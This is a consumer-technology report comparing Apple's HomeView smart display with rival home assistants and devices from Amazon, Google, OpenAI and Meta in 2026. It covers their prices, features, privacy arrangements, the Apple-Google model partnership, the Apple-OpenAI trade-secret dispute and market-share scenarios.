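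Amazon's early start gives it an advantage in accessories. The Echo Show 8 has a built-in radio for Zigbee, an older wireless standard that many bulbs and sensors use, so it can control them directly. To control a Zigbee bulb, a HomeView owner needs a separate bridge from the bulb's maker. A household starting with new Matter products would notice much less difference.

The Echo Show and HomeView each have privacy advantages. The Echo Show has an off button that HomeView lacks, and a visitor can see that someone has pressed it. But Amazon sends spoken requests to its servers, and in March 2025 it withdrew an option that had let owners of some Echos keep the recordings on the device. Owners can still tell Amazon not to save their recordings. HomeView handles some requests on the device and compares faces and voices there. Someone who worries about being overheard in the bedroom might reasonably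 prefer the Echo Show for its button, but there is more reason to choose Apple if the concern is what a company learns over ten years.

Naresh (2026), in *5 Of The Best Apple HomeView Alternatives That Cost Way Less*, acknowledged that HomeView contains a lot of technology but thought $299 was expensive for a countertop device.

### The price of a basic Amazon setup

Amazon's doorbells range from very cheap to expensive, so two versions of the basket are more useful than one. The first is the least a buyer might reasonably spend with an Echo Show 8. The second is closer to Apple's basket, with a high-resolution wired doorbell and AI descriptions of the video. Both use 2025 US list prices before tax, and current prices may differ.

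| Item | Cheaper version | Closer to Apple's |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Echo Show 8 (4th generation) | $179.99 | $179.99 |
| Ring Battery Doorbell or Wired Doorbell Pro | $99.99 | $249.99 |
| Amazon Smart Thermostat | $79.99 | $79.99 |
| Ring plan, 12 months at $4.99 or $19.99 | $59.88 | $239.88 |
| **Total for the first year** | **$419.85** | **$749.85** |

The cheaper version costs just under half of Apple's $868.78. The closer match saves only about $119, almost exactly the price difference between the two displays. Amazon's thermostat is $120 cheaper than LG's or Schneider's, but Ring's top plan costs $120 a year more than Apple's plan for one camera, so these differences cancel out. In a house with four cameras, Ring's advantage would come less from the price of a single doorbell and more from the subscription. Its top plan costs the same for any number of cameras, while Apple charges $59.99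 a month for up to five.

Neither total includes Prime, which costs $139 a year. Adding it only for Alexa+ would raise the second basket to $888.85, slightly more than Apple's. Most people considering an Echo Show probably have Prime already, and those who don't can still buy the cheaper basket and Prime for about $310 less than Apple's basket.

### Amazon's early response to HomeView

Amazon soon began selling HomeView, and by 17 October, four days after the announcement, iClarified had reported the first discount on preorders there. *Apple HomeView vs. Echo Show* (Levytam, 2026), published on the same site, compares the device with the Echo Show 8 and 11. Commenting on Amazon's results at the end of October, Jassy listed groceries, the pharmacy, satellite internet and robotaxis as newer businesses that were making progress, but not Alexa. Amazon had less reason to hurry than Apple because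 about two-thirds of American smart-speaker owners already used its devices and it had a cheaper display on sale before Christmas.

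## Google: Gemini for Home, Nest and its agreement with Apple

Google makes about a quarter of the smart speakers in American homes, far fewer than Amazon but several times as many as Apple. It also owns Nest, which made the smart thermostat popular before Google bought it for $3.2 billion in 2014. Google now sells cameras and doorbells under the Nest name. It is weaker in displays. Its most recent one dates from 2023, and by August 2026 its online shop had none left. Google supplies Apple with some of the technology behind Siri AI, so it has a stake in HomeView as well as a reason to compete with it.

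### Google's speakers and displays

The Google Home Speaker went on sale on 25 June 2026 for $99.99. It was Google's first new speaker in six years, according to eWeek's *Google Gemini Home Speaker Launches June 25 as $99.99 Smart-Home AI Hub* (2026). The speaker costs $49 less than the new HomePod mini and has a switch that mutes the microphones. Droid Life (2026) lists it as a border router for Thread 1.3, the version before the one that lets new devices join an existing Thread network.

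| Device | Type | On sale since | US launch price | Status in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google Home Speaker | Speaker | June 2026 | $99.99 | On sale |
| Nest Audio | Speaker | October 2020 | $99.99 | Out of production |
| Nest Mini (2nd generation) | Speaker | October 2019 | $49 | Out of production |
| Pixel Tablet with dock | 11-inch tablet and display | June 2023 | $499 | Unavailable from Google in August |
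| Nest Hub (2nd generation) | 7-inch display | March 2021 | $99.99 | Unavailable from Google in August |
| Nest Hub Max | 10-inch display | September 2019 | $229 | Unavailable from Google in August |

Google confirmed in June that it had stopped making the Nest Mini and Nest Audio, according to Android Authority's *Google confirms* (2026). 9to5Google noted that Google no longer had a cheaper speaker for newcomers. A family that wants speakers in three rooms now pays about $300 instead of $150.

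The displays went out of stock more gradually. In the early summer, Android Authority described the three models as "barely hanging on by a thread", with most colours sold out. Its article *Where are all Google's smart displays?* (2026) reported that all three were unavailable by 21 August. Google didn't respond when the site asked why. The Nest Mini and Nest Audio had also gone out of stock shortly before Google confirmed that they were discontinued, though the displays' shortage could be temporary.

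There are signs of a successor. *Google smart home hub leak reveals larger screen and built-in camera* (Wilmot, 2026) covered an unconfirmed leak in July. Google's Anish Kattukaran had earlier told Android Authority that the company was "definitely committed to smart displays". He thought a device with a microphone, a speaker and a screen was almost ideal for Gemini, Google's family of AI models. But Google had not launched a successor by early December.

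On the day of Apple's announcement, Schoon (2026) asked in *Hey Google, where is the next Nest Hub?* why Google had gone five years without a new Nest Hub. Two weeks later, Amazon launched new Echo speakers and another display. Schoon (2026) compared them with Google's thin range in *Amazon's latest Echo smart displays and speakers reinforce Google Home's lost lead*. Google had a new assistant ready for Christmas but no new display for it.

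### How Gemini for Home differs from Google Assistant

Gemini for Home replaces Google Assistant's fixed commands with language models, much as Alexa+ did for Alexa, so people can phrase their requests more freely.

*Meet the new Google Home Speaker, built for Gemini* (Chen and Alexander, 2026) gives examples of requests the assistant can handle. Users can ask it to turn off every light except the bedside lamp, or to dim the kitchen lights, play music and set a timer in one sentence. They can also correct themselves halfway through. If they ask about the weather at a team's next baseball game, the assistant finds the date and place, then looks up the forecast. After it answers, the microphone stays on for a few seconds so that users can ask a follow-up without repeating "Hey Google".

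A home assistant has to know what is in the house as well as understand the request. The release notes from Google (2026) describe many fixes of this kind. "Turn off the kitchen" now affects only the lights. Gemini checks the manufacturer's description of a product, so a lamp named "Table Glow" responds to "turn on the lights" even without "light" in its name. People with two homes no longer risk switching off the lights in both.

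### Camera footage, automations and subscriptions

Gemini can write a description of what a Nest camera has recorded, such as a landscaper pruning the roses. People can then search the footage by voice, asking whether a package came or when the dog went outside. Since March 2026, subscribers to the top plan can also ask about what is happening now, such as whether the back gate is open. A feature called Home Brief summarises the day's events each evening.

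Voice search makes it easier for anyone in the house to find footage, including people the owner may not want to see it. Google lets the household's managers limit searches of past video to people whose voices it recognises, or let guests and children search too. Gemini writes its descriptions of the footage on Google's servers, not on a hub in the home.

Google is ahead of Apple in using AI to write automations. Google says owners can type what they want, such as a routine for film nights, and let Gemini create it. But when Google added triggers in March for a running oven or an armed alarm system, they worked only in the manual editor.

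The app has also become a little better at explaining faults. If a lamp goes offline because the link to its maker's account has expired, the app now identifies the cause and offers to reconnect it with one tap. This is a small example of the self-repair that Circana's Paul Gagnon hoped AI would bring to the home.

Many of Gemini for Home's features cost extra. oracore.dev's *Google Gemini Home Speaker lands June 25 for $99.99* gives the prices of the two Google Home Premium plans. Google's *Learn about Gemini for Home voice assistant* and the release notes list the features.

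| Feature | Free | Standard, $10 a month | Advanced, $20 a month |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Questions, timers, lists, music and accessory control | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Follow-up questions without the wake word | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Gemini Live, a longer conversation that people can interrupt | No | Yes | Yes |
| Written descriptions of camera events | No | No | Yes |
| Voice search of camera footage | No | No | Yes |
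| Home Brief | No | No | Yes |

Someone who only wants lights and timers therefore gets most of the benefit without paying. The subscription matters much more to camera owners.

### A year of early access

Google began offering Gemini for Home in October 2025 to people who asked for early access. In April 2026 it added 16 countries, and by August the programme covered 20 countries and ten languages. Eleven of those countries are in the European Union, where Apple doesn't sell HomeView. Apple does sell it in India and Singapore, which weren't on Google's list.

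Most old devices can switch to Gemini for Home. Even the original Google Home from 2016 supports most of the new features, though not Gemini Live. But if one person accepts the invitation, Gemini replaces Google Assistant for the whole household, and nobody can reverse the change. Amazon, by contrast, let Prime members go back to the old Alexa for a while.

*Google Assistant will stop working on smart speakers and displays* (Schenck, 2026) reports that Gemini will replace Assistant on all of Google's home devices on 2 August 2027, including for people who have declined to switch. Google also plans to retire the separate Nest app. In *I replaced Google Assistant with Gemini across my smart home*, Grush (2026) considers Assistant long past its prime.

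The early version had trouble with tasks that Assistant had handled for years. Until March 2026, Gemini couldn't reliably snooze an alarm or set one for every weekday. Later fixes dealt with alarms set for the wrong half of the day, songs by the wrong artist and shopping lists that Gemini wrongly claimed didn't exist. Google also had to stop it from cutting people off in mid-sentence. (The release notes themselves carry a warning that Google writes them with Gemini's help and that they may need correcting.)

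Speed was another problem. Google announced in April that it had cut up to 1.5 seconds from commands for lights and plugs, so some of those commands must previously have taken longer than that, which is slow compared with using a wall switch.

Complaints continued after these repairs. In August, TechRadar's *‘I just hope this all gets fixed soon’* reported that users wanted Google to fix missing and broken features before adding new ones. At the end of October, Diaz (2026) wrote in *Gemini acting funny?* that the assistant had recently been having problems and that Google was releasing a large patch.

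The mood improved somewhat in November. *From easier entry to smarter savings, here's what's new in Google Home* (Alexander, 2026) announced keyless entry, better audio alerts and a faster Gemini. *Gemini for Home gets faster responses, smoother chats, and fixes* (Keverenge, 2026) reported on 25 November that the speed gains for common commands had reached everyone, along with fixes for follow-up questions and the command that stops music. *Google Home and Gemini Get 19+ Changes in Fresh Update* (Kellen, 2026) counted at least 19 changes in that update.

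In between, *Gemini for Home is winning praise from new users* (Steele, 2026) described a Reddit user who had expected the new assistant to be horrible and was surprised by how quickly it controlled the lights. Such praise was notable after a year of mostly complaints, but it is weak evidence. People rarely post when a command works as usual, and Google hasn't published how often Gemini gets commands wrong. The repairs are better evidence that the early complaints were justified and that the assistant has improved.

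### HomeView beside the Pixel Tablet and the Nest Hub

Android Authority, a site that mainly covers Google's products, published two opposite opinions of HomeView within a day of each other in October, before either writer could try it.

Boxall (2026), in *The Apple HomeView already lost*, preferred his Pixel Tablet to HomeView. The tablet works as a smart display when it sits on its speaker dock, and he can lift it off and carry it to another room. Magnets in its back hold it on his refrigerator, where he watches videos while he cooks. HomeView has no battery or video apps, and its screen doesn't come off the base. Boxall's Echo Show 11 hasn't replaced the tablet in his kitchen for the same reasons.

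He said the tablet has a slow processor and a screen that isn't very good, and that he has to raise his voice or move closer before it responds. The $100 Google Home Speaker answered faster, and once picked up his request to stop a timer when he was in the garden. He found controlling the home by touch on the tablet "frustratingly clunky", but this hardly bothered him because he uses voice for almost everything.

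A portable screen suits one person better than a family. If someone takes the tablet to bed, the kitchen loses its display, and a visitor who wants to turn on the lights has nothing to tap. Google seems to know about this problem, since in March it added an automation that can send a notification if the tablet isn't back on its dock by 9 p.m. Boxall makes a good case for a detachable screen, but a new buyer couldn't easily follow his example because the tablet cost $200 more than HomeView does and Google no longer had it in stock.

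Bhutani instead wanted a small wall-mounted screen that anyone passing could use. Google has never sold one designed for that. His first Nest Hub had excited him because he could turn off a light with a tap, but he felt that displays had not progressed since, and he hoped HomeView would be the "wake-up call" that Google and Amazon needed. Another Nest Hub owner at Android Authority described an ageing, slow and sometimes unresponsive device that had lost features over the years.

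Bhutani is right about the hardware, which Google has barely updated since 2021, but less so about the ideas. In 2019, seven years before HomeView, the Nest Hub Max could already recognise a face and show that person's calendar, without needing an iPhone nearby. Apple has added a second check, a better screen and a much faster chip to something Google built and then neglected. The Nest Hub's software has also changed a great deal in the past year, because it now runs Gemini.

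### What Gemini contributes to Siri AI

Apple and Google confirmed their agreement on 12 January 2026. In a joint statement published by Google (2026), they described a multi-year collaboration in which Apple would base its next AI models on Google's Gemini models and cloud technology. Apple had concluded that Google's technology was "the most capable foundation" for its models.

In June Apple gave more detail. Apple described a family of five models, custom-built in collaboration with Google.

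| Model | Where it runs | Purpose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AFM 3 Core | Apple devices | A small general model |
| AFM 3 Core Advanced | Apple's most capable devices | Includes natural voices and dictation |
| AFM 3 Cloud | Apple's servers | Quick answers to most server requests |
| ADM 3 Cloud | Apple's servers | Creating and editing images |
| AFM 3 Cloud Pro | Nvidia chips in Google's data centres | Complex reasoning and tasks that use several tools |

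MacRumors' *Apple's New AI Models Contain 'None' of Google's Gemini Assistant* (2026) reports that Apple's AI chief, Amar Subramanya, told journalists Apple had trained the first four models on its own data and refined them "using outputs from Gemini frontier models". In this method, called distillation, a large model answers many questions and a smaller one learns to produce similar answers. The smaller model gains some of the larger one's ability without containing a copy of it.

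Google's part in Cloud Pro is less clear. Subramanya compared its quality to that of the best Gemini models but didn't explain how it was related to them. Apple's technical description says that all five models shared "a common initial foundation", which it doesn't identify, and that Apple trained them on cloud TPUs, Google's own AI chips. The January statement referred to models based on Gemini, which suggests a closer connection than "refined using outputs" does.

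*Large-Model AI for Apple Devices* quotes Subramanya as calling the models "distillation-based, not a wholesale adoption of Gemini". MacRumors presents those words as its reporter's summary, following Subramanya's remark about the four models that run on Apple's chips. They don't establish whether that description applies to Cloud Pro.

Craig Federighi, Apple's software chief, told the same journalists that Siri AI contains no part of Google Assistant, Google Search or the models Google offers its own customers. Apple's software routes each request to a model, searches the user's messages and calendar, and finds answers about current events through a service Apple built. Siri AI and Gemini for Home are therefore separate assistants that can give quite different answers, and one can fail at a task the other handles well.

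Apple called its collaboration with Google "deep" at its developer conference, according to MacRumors' *Apple Reveals New AI Architecture Built Around Google Gemini Models* (2026). But its main press release that day, *WWDC26* (2026), introduced Siri AI without naming Google.

### What Google can see

HomeView's most demanding requests may go to Cloud Pro, which runs on Google's machines. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* explains how Apple intends to keep Google from reading them. The device encrypts each request and sends it only to a server running software that Apple has approved. The server decrypts the request inside a sealed part of its processor, which even the data centre's operator isn't supposed to be able to see into, and deletes the data after answering. Apple also keeps a permanent record of every Google machine in the system, so that nobody can add a tampered one without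 being noticed.

Google confirmed in January that it wouldn't receive Apple users' data, AppleInsider reported. Google can presumably see how much computing power Apple uses, and so roughly how heavily Siri AI's most advanced model is used, but it couldn't learn anything about a particular family's calendar from that.

These are the companies' own assurances. Apple promised to publish the software for inspection and to give security researchers access to working servers, which is more than most AI companies offer. But it said the Google servers would get the full set of protections only gradually over the summer. According to InfoQ (2026), updated security documents were due later in the year, and neither company had revealed which of Google's data centres were involved. Anyone who trusts Apple's servers has good reason to trust these too, though a fault in Google's or Nvidia's hardware could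 now expose Apple's customers.

### Depending on a rival

Bloomberg's *Apple, Google Confirm Multiyear Deal for AI Technology, Siri* (2026) cited an earlier Bloomberg report that Apple planned to pay Google about $1 billion a year, though the companies haven't disclosed the terms. If the figure is right, it is small for Apple and much less than Google pays Apple. Google paid Apple $20 billion in 2022, mainly to be the default search engine in Safari, according to court documents. With so much at stake in its other business with Apple, Google has little reason to damage Siri to sell a few more speakers.

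Apple's larger problem is that it takes longer than Google to put new models into its products. Google can add a model to its own speakers as soon as it is ready, as it did with Gemini 3.1 in the spring. Apple has to train its models on what Gemini produces, test them and release them in a software update, and by then Google may have released a newer one. Apple also showed its weakness by signing the agreement, since it had spent years trying to build a better Siri alone.

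If the agreement ended, the four models on Apple's own chips could keep working, because a distilled model runs without its teacher model. They would no longer improve with Google's help. Cloud Pro would be more seriously affected. Apple controls its software, but the system relies on Google's Titan security chip and would need changes before it could run in another company's data centres.

AppleInsider argued that none of this should concern users, who deal with Apple's software and not Google's code. Other products support that view. Apple has long bought iPhone screens from Samsung, its biggest rival in phones, and few people choose a phone by who made its screen. Alexa+ uses models from Anthropic. Someone buying a HomeView will notice whether Siri turns on the right lamp, how long it takes and whether the display shows private messages to guests, and Apple is responsible for all three.

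This argument is convincing for someone choosing a display this Christmas, but less so over the life of the device, because people keep these products for many years and the agreement's length is secret. A buyer can't know who will be helping Apple improve Siri in 2032, although the same uncertainty applies to any assistant that runs on a company's servers. Google's own customers, for example, have no choice about losing Assistant next August.

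### The price of a basic Google setup

Google's shop ran out of displays in August, so a buyer would have to find the one in this basket at another shop and might pay more or less than the price below. Hardware prices are US launch prices before tax, and subscription prices are the total of 12 monthly payments.

| Item | Cheaper version | Closer to Apple's |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nest Hub (2nd generation) or Nest Hub Max | $99.99 | $229.00 |
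| Nest Doorbell (wired, 3rd generation) | $179.99 | $179.99 |
| Nest Thermostat | $129.99 | $129.99 |
| Google Home Premium, Standard or Advanced | $120.00 | $240.00 |
| **Total for the first year** | **$529.97** | **$778.98** |

The second version has the larger display, with a camera, and includes written descriptions of the doorbell's footage. It costs about $90 less than Apple's basket and $29 more than Amazon's similar one. Paying annually for the Advanced plan saves another $40. The cheaper version costs about $110 more than Amazon's, mainly because Google has no $100 doorbell.

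As with Ring's top plan, a household pays Google the same no matter how many cameras it has. Buyers who want Google's best thermostat, the Nest Learning Thermostat, pay $150 more, which makes the second basket more expensive than Apple's. Both Nest thermostats support Matter, so an Apple household could pair the cheaper one with a HomeView and spend $70 less than it would on LG's thermostat.

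## OpenAI, Meta and devices designed around an AI assistant

Apple's new competitors include OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Meta, which owns Facebook and WhatsApp. Neither sells doorbells, locks or thermostats. The day after the HomeView announcement, Fried described two approaches to AI hardware. Apple, Amazon and Google are putting better assistants into familiar speakers and displays, while OpenAI and Meta are designing new kinds of device around an assistant.

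A company that improves a familiar device already has customers, shops and compatible accessories, but it also keeps the old product's compromises, such as the pieces of iPad and CarPlay software that HomeView reuses. Starting afresh lets a company design everything for conversation, but it then has to give people a reason to carry or plug in another device. OpenAI's first device is reportedly a speaker, so it may compete with HomeView for a place in the kitchen.

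### What OpenAI has confirmed about its devices

*Not just one* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that OpenAI first talked about hardware in 2024, when it began working with Jony Ive, Apple's former head of design. On 21 May 2025, Ive and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, released a video about their plans. *The io device is mysterious and important* (Lovejoy, 2025) called it a strong candidate for the most frustrating video of the year. OpenAI bought Ive's hardware company, io, for $6.5 billion, completing the purchase in July 2025.

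OpenAI has said little about the product since. Its president, Greg Brockman, told the journalist Joanna Stern in July 2026 that the company was working on a "family of devices". He said they were "coming soon" but gave no date.

iyO, a startup that was planning its own audio computer, filed a trademark suit against OpenAI over the similar name io. OpenAI told the court that its first product would not be an AI-powered wearable and that it no longer planned to use that name, 9to5Mac reported. The judge still granted iyO an injunction against its use.

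Everything else about the device comes from unnamed sources. In February 2026, The Information reported that a speaker with a camera was due in early 2027 and that OpenAI was also developing a lamp and considering glasses, according to MacRumors' *Jony Ive's First OpenAI Device Will Be Smart Speaker With Camera* (2026). In July, Bloomberg reported that the speaker would have no screen and that people could move it around the home. It would also have a battery and parts that move on their own, according to Constantin's *OpenAI’s first Jony Ive device is a screen-free speaker* (2026), which cites the same report. TechSpot's *OpenAI's mysterious ChatGPT device is a $300+ doughnut-shaped smart speaker* also relies on Bloomberg.

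| Claim | Status | Where it comes from |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI owns io | Confirmed | OpenAI |
| It is developing several devices | Confirmed | Brockman, July 2026 |
| The first is not a wearable | Confirmed | OpenAI, in court |
| None will carry the io name | Confirmed | OpenAI, in court |
| The first is a portable home speaker without a screen | Reported | Bloomberg |
| It has a camera | Reported | The Information and Bloomberg |
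| It is doughnut-shaped and costs more than $300 | Reported | Bloomberg |
| OpenAI will show it in 2026 and sell it in 2027 | Reported | Bloomberg |
| A lamp, and perhaps glasses, will follow | Reported | The Information |

Both news organisations report a speaker with a camera in 2027, so that part is more credible than the shape or the price. The dates are less certain. OpenAI had released no device by early December 2026, and in a court filing at the end of November it still described its devices as in development. To meet the reported schedule, it would have had to show the speaker within about four weeks. Bloomberg's sources also gave several dates for HomeView that Apple missed.

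### Apple and OpenAI in court

Apple sued OpenAI in July 2026, accusing it of using former Apple employees to steal trade secrets. (CBS News' *OpenAI countersues Apple over allegations of stealing trade secrets* dates the suit to June, but OpenAI says Apple sued five months after Apple's lawyers sent a letter in February.) The defendants include OpenAI engineer Chang Liu, io, and OpenAI's chief hardware officer, Tang Tan, who spent 24 years at Apple and was a vice-president of product design for the iPhone and Apple Watch.

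OpenAI and both men deny the accusations. OpenAI wrote in *Apple is getting this wrong* (2026) that it neither has nor wants Apple's secrets. It published messages in which Apple employees asked Liu for help with their work after he had left. The messages support OpenAI's claim that Apple's staff started some of the contact, but they don't show what happened to every file in dispute.

In mid-October, OpenAI agreed not to use the disputed trade secrets and to collect forensic copies of 14 employees' devices (Levytam, *OpenAI Agrees Not to Use Allegedly Stolen Apple Trade Secrets*, 2026). The judge said he was "highly likely" to grant Apple an injunction (Claims Journal, *Apple-OpenAI Judge Says He's 'Likely' to Side With iPhone Maker*, 2026). By late November, Apple was saying that OpenAI had "already been ordered" to stop using its confidential information.

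How much this delays OpenAI depends on what the court forbids. A ban on using Apple's secrets would cause little delay if OpenAI has none. But the law firm Lowenstein Sandler noted that an order could also restrict suppliers, manufacturing processes or work by former Apple employees. In that case, the firm said, OpenAI might have to pause or redo parts of its programme.

OpenAI countersued on 27 November. It accused Apple of threatening suppliers that work with both companies and of obtaining OpenAI's secrets by rehiring a man who had spent six months at OpenAI. In October, OpenAI had said that he sent more than 100 confidential files, including images of unreleased devices, to personal accounts. Apple replied at the time that its own investigation had found no confidential OpenAI material, according to Inquisitr's *OpenAI countersues Apple, says 400 workers left iPhone maker to join it*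 (2026). Apple's case is due to go to trial on 19 July 2027. If OpenAI releases the speaker in early 2027, pretrial orders will matter more to the launch than the verdict.

### Meta's Charm

Meta is further along. It showed the Muse Charm, a $299 pocket-sized device, on 23 September 2026, opened orders on 1 December and set the launch for 3 December. For now, Meta sells it only in the US and only through its Muse app, where customers have to ask their AI agent to order one, according to *Meta's Muse Charm is on sale now for $299* (Bell, 2026).

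Meta describes the Charm as "the first device made for Muse, your personal AI agent". The owner presses a button on the side and speaks. A small touchscreen shows the agent as a cartoon character, and the owner chooses its name, appearance and voice. Meta's examples of what Muse can do include taking notes in a meeting, finding a cheaper flight to Rome and reminding the owner to bring the cake to a friend's birthday. It can also do research or track prices in the background and report back later.

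Meta encourages buyers of the Charm to leave their phones behind. The device has its own 5G connection, which is free for the first 12 months, and Meta says the battery lasts up to 24 hours.

All these examples concern one person's day, and none involves a light or a lock. The Charm therefore competes with HomeView more as a place to keep reminders and ask questions than as a home controller. The two devices cost the same, but one HomeView can hold profiles for up to six people, while a family of four would need four Charms, costing $1,196 in total.

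Meta is also adding Muse to its smart glasses. One new model has no camera, which Meta presented as an answer to privacy concerns, according to The Straits Times' *Meta launches AI gadget Charm as race for post-smartphone hardware heats up* (2026).

### How they could compete with Apple in the home

OpenAI and Meta can already reach Apple's customers through their phones. Apple built ChatGPT into Siri under a partnership announced in 2024, and JURIST's *Apple challenges OpenAI’s hardware push in trade-secret lawsuit* (2026) reported that Apple's suit doesn't challenge that agreement. Someone who asks ChatGPT on a phone how long to roast a chicken doesn't need to ask HomeView. If enough people do this, Apple loses part of the benefit of Siri AI and has to justify HomeView's price with photos, timers and light switches.

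People use these assistants on their phones, but there is no good evidence that this reduces sales of speakers or displays. US smart-speaker sales fell in 2024 and 2025 while chatbots were spreading, but the fall could have had other causes.

A phone assistant could also control accessories. Apple's HomeKit framework lets other companies' iPhone apps do this with the owner's permission, which is how Eve's app can control other brands' products. ChatGPT or Muse could in principle turn off the lights the same way, though Apple would set the terms.

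There is much better evidence that the newcomers compete for Apple's staff. OpenAI said in its countersuit that 400 people had left Apple to join OpenAI. The figure supports OpenAI's argument that Apple sued out of fear of a competitor, but both companies could check it against their employment records. Meta hired Alan Dye, Apple's head of interface design. The Charm came out of Dye's new design lab and Meta's AI group, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Meta Debuts Dedicated ‘Charm’ Device for Using Muse AI* (2026).

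It is harder to tell whether these departures have hurt Apple's home products. HomeView's hardware was working before OpenAI bought io. Losing designers such as Dye could help explain its unfinished software, but so could Apple's decision to build that software from parts of older systems. The departures may affect Apple's next devices more than HomeView.

Matter offers a third way into the smart home, because a company can build a speaker that controls Matter accessories without making any itself. Suppose a family has LG's lock on Apple Home and buys a Matter speaker from OpenAI. If the lock supports Matter, as Schock listed, the family could share it with the new speaker and keep using it through HomeView. The speaker wouldn't need its own Thread radio if the house had a HomePod mini. The family could then ask either assistant to lock the door, and might gradually stop using one of them.

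Kanchwala relayed in *OpenAI's First Hardware Device By Jony Ive To Be A Screenless Speaker* that the speaker would control smart appliances and learn its users' habits. OpenAI hasn't confirmed this. It could connect the speaker to appliances through Matter or through separate agreements with manufacturers.

### What Apple controls

Apple's strongest advantage over both companies is the iPhone, which gives HomeView access to its owner's messages and calendar. An OpenAI speaker would have to get much of that information elsewhere, for example from an online calendar that the owner connects. It couldn't search conversations in Apple's Messages app, which Apple doesn't open to other companies' apps. Horne (2026) wrote in *OpenAI's first hardware device sounds half-speaker, half-robot* that the speaker may use personal data to make unprompted suggestions. This gap could therefore matter a great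 deal to OpenAI. It would matter less in a home with Android phones, where HomeView can't access anyone's messages either.

Apple also has its own shops, where it can show HomeView next to the iPhone. Meta has to reach iPhone owners through Apple's App Store, since they need the Muse app to buy a Charm. OpenAI has no shops, but other retailers would probably be glad to stock a ChatGPT speaker, so this is easier to fix than its lack of access to messages.

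Matter would only partly solve the accessory problem. A family could use LG's lock and thermostat with a new speaker, but probably couldn't see video from LG's doorbell on it. Amazon and Google also restrict other companies' access to much of their camera systems. A newcomer without cameras would have to either work with smaller brands or persuade each of these rivals to share access.

Trust may be the hardest thing to win. OpenAI's reported speaker has a camera, and The Information's sources said the company designed it to learn about its users and their surroundings. HomeView has a camera too, but Apple has spent years promoting privacy, while OpenAI hasn't explained where it would process what its camera sees. Meta had difficulty with trust when it launched the Portal, a smart display with a camera, in 2018, while Facebook was dealing with a privacy scandal. The Portal never won a large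 market share, and Meta dropped it in 2022.

### The record of earlier AI gadgets

Companies have tried to sell a separate device for an AI assistant before. In 2024 Humane, founded by two former Apple employees, launched the AI Pin, a small computer that clipped to clothing, answered questions and projected text onto the wearer's palm. It cost $699 plus $24 a month, and reviewers found it slow and unreliable. Humane discontinued it in February 2025 and sold most of the company's assets to HP for $116 million. The pins lost nearly all their functions at the end of that month, when Humane shut down its servers. The Rabbit R1, a $199 handheld assistant released in spring 2024, drew similar complaints from reviewers.

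Both gadgets were bad at tasks that most buyers' phones already handled well. The Charm costs less than half as much as the AI Pin, its first year of mobile service is free, and AI models are much better than they were in 2024. Muse also had users before the device existed. But the Charm's owners still have phones, so Meta has to show that pressing its button is enough of an improvement on taking out a phone.

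The Echo was also a new kind of device built around an assistant. It succeeded where the AI Pin failed partly because it could respond to a request from across the kitchen while the cook's hands were wet, which phones did poorly at the time. It also never needed charging, and a cheap version soon followed.

OpenAI's reported speaker has more in common with the Echo than with the AI Pin. Wallace (2026), in *OpenAI's first device sounds more like an Alexa beater*, likewise saw it as more of a threat to Amazon than to the iPhone. At over $300, though, it would cost about as much as the full-size HomePod, and it would have one of the best assistants available. Strong sales would therefore suggest that Siri hurt HomePod sales more than the price did. That would be encouraging for Apple's new assistant, but Apple would also have another competitor.

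## How analysts read the launch

Commentators on Apple's launch described much the same products but had different buyers in mind. Some judged HomeView by whether it could win customers from Amazon and Google. Others thought it would appeal to people who had so far avoided smart-home devices, or mainly to households that already used iPhones.

Two of the commentators, Paul Gagnon and Ben Wood, study markets for a living, and Fried interviewed both. Gagnon is a vice-president at Circana, which sells sales data to manufacturers and shops. Wood is chief analyst at CCS Insight, a British firm that sells research and advice to technology companies. Neither firm earns money directly from HomeView sales, but firms like these can sell more research when their clients expect a market to grow.

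Websites that recommend products have a more direct interest. Android Authority, which published Bhutani's hopeful article about HomeView, may earn a commission when readers buy through its links.

### Catching up with Amazon and Google

Analysts most often described the launch as an attempt by Apple to catch up. In *Apple unveils HomeView as AI fuels new challenge to Amazon and Google*, Patel (2026) wrote that HomeView strengthens Apple in a market where it has historically struggled to match those two companies. Bishop also treated the new range as a challenge to Amazon's Echo and Ring.

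Apple has closed much of the product gap with Amazon and Google. Before October it had no smart-home display, and now it has one whose hardware nearly every reviewer liked. It is still behind on price and probably on the assistant.

A price cut looks unlikely for now. Tsai (2026), in *Apple’s Q4 2026 Results*, quotes a summary of Reuters' reporting that Apple expects to pay more for memory chips in the last quarter of 2026. Apple's new chief executive, John Ternus, called the increases "unprecedented". Snell (2026), in *He admit it!*, writes that Apple had already raised prices across its range and was still absorbing some of the cost. Amazon has to buy memory too, so the price gap may not grow, but Apple has little room to narrow it.

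Catching up in the number of homes is much harder, partly because the market has been shrinking. The two yearly declines Circana found left US smart-speaker sales at about 85% of their 2023 level (0.91 × 0.93 = 0.846), so sales would have to grow by 18% to recover.

Smart display sales recovered somewhat in 2026, but Circana had already seen this by mid-October, a month before customers could get a HomeView. Amazon had introduced new Echo Shows in late 2025 and raised the price of at least one of them, and either change could have increased dollar sales. The recovery is a mildly good sign for Apple's timing, though it also means that some people who wanted a new display had just bought one.

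### How many buyers Apple would need

As an illustration rather than a forecast, suppose 100 American households own a smart speaker or display and 7 of them have one from Apple, as in Bishop's figure. For Apple to reach a quarter of all owners, 24 households new to the market would have to buy its devices, because (7 + 24) / (100 + 24) = 25%.

That assumes every new household chooses Apple. If only half do, the market has to gain 72 households, 36 of them Apple's, for the same result. If no more than a quarter choose Apple, new households alone can't raise its share to 25%, however many there are.

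Apple would need fewer buyers if Echo and Google owners added a HomeView to the devices they already have. The number of households that own a device would then stay at 100, and 18 more Apple households would be enough.

| Who buys from Apple | New Apple households | All owners afterwards | Apple's share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New households, all of which choose Apple | 24 | 124 | 25% |
| New households, half of which choose Apple | 36 | 172 | 25% |
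| Existing owners of other brands | 18 | 100 | 25% |

The last case would look like a big success for Apple in a survey of owners, but Amazon would not have lost any households, because these families would own both brands. They might use HomeView in the kitchen and keep their Echos in the bedrooms.

Apple's share would be much lower if analysts counted devices. Suppose the 100 households have 200 speakers and displays, 12 of them from Apple. Adding 18 HomeViews brings Apple to 30 out of 218, or about 14%. So if Apple is reported to have "25% of the market" in 2028, the meaning will depend on whether the figure counts households or devices.

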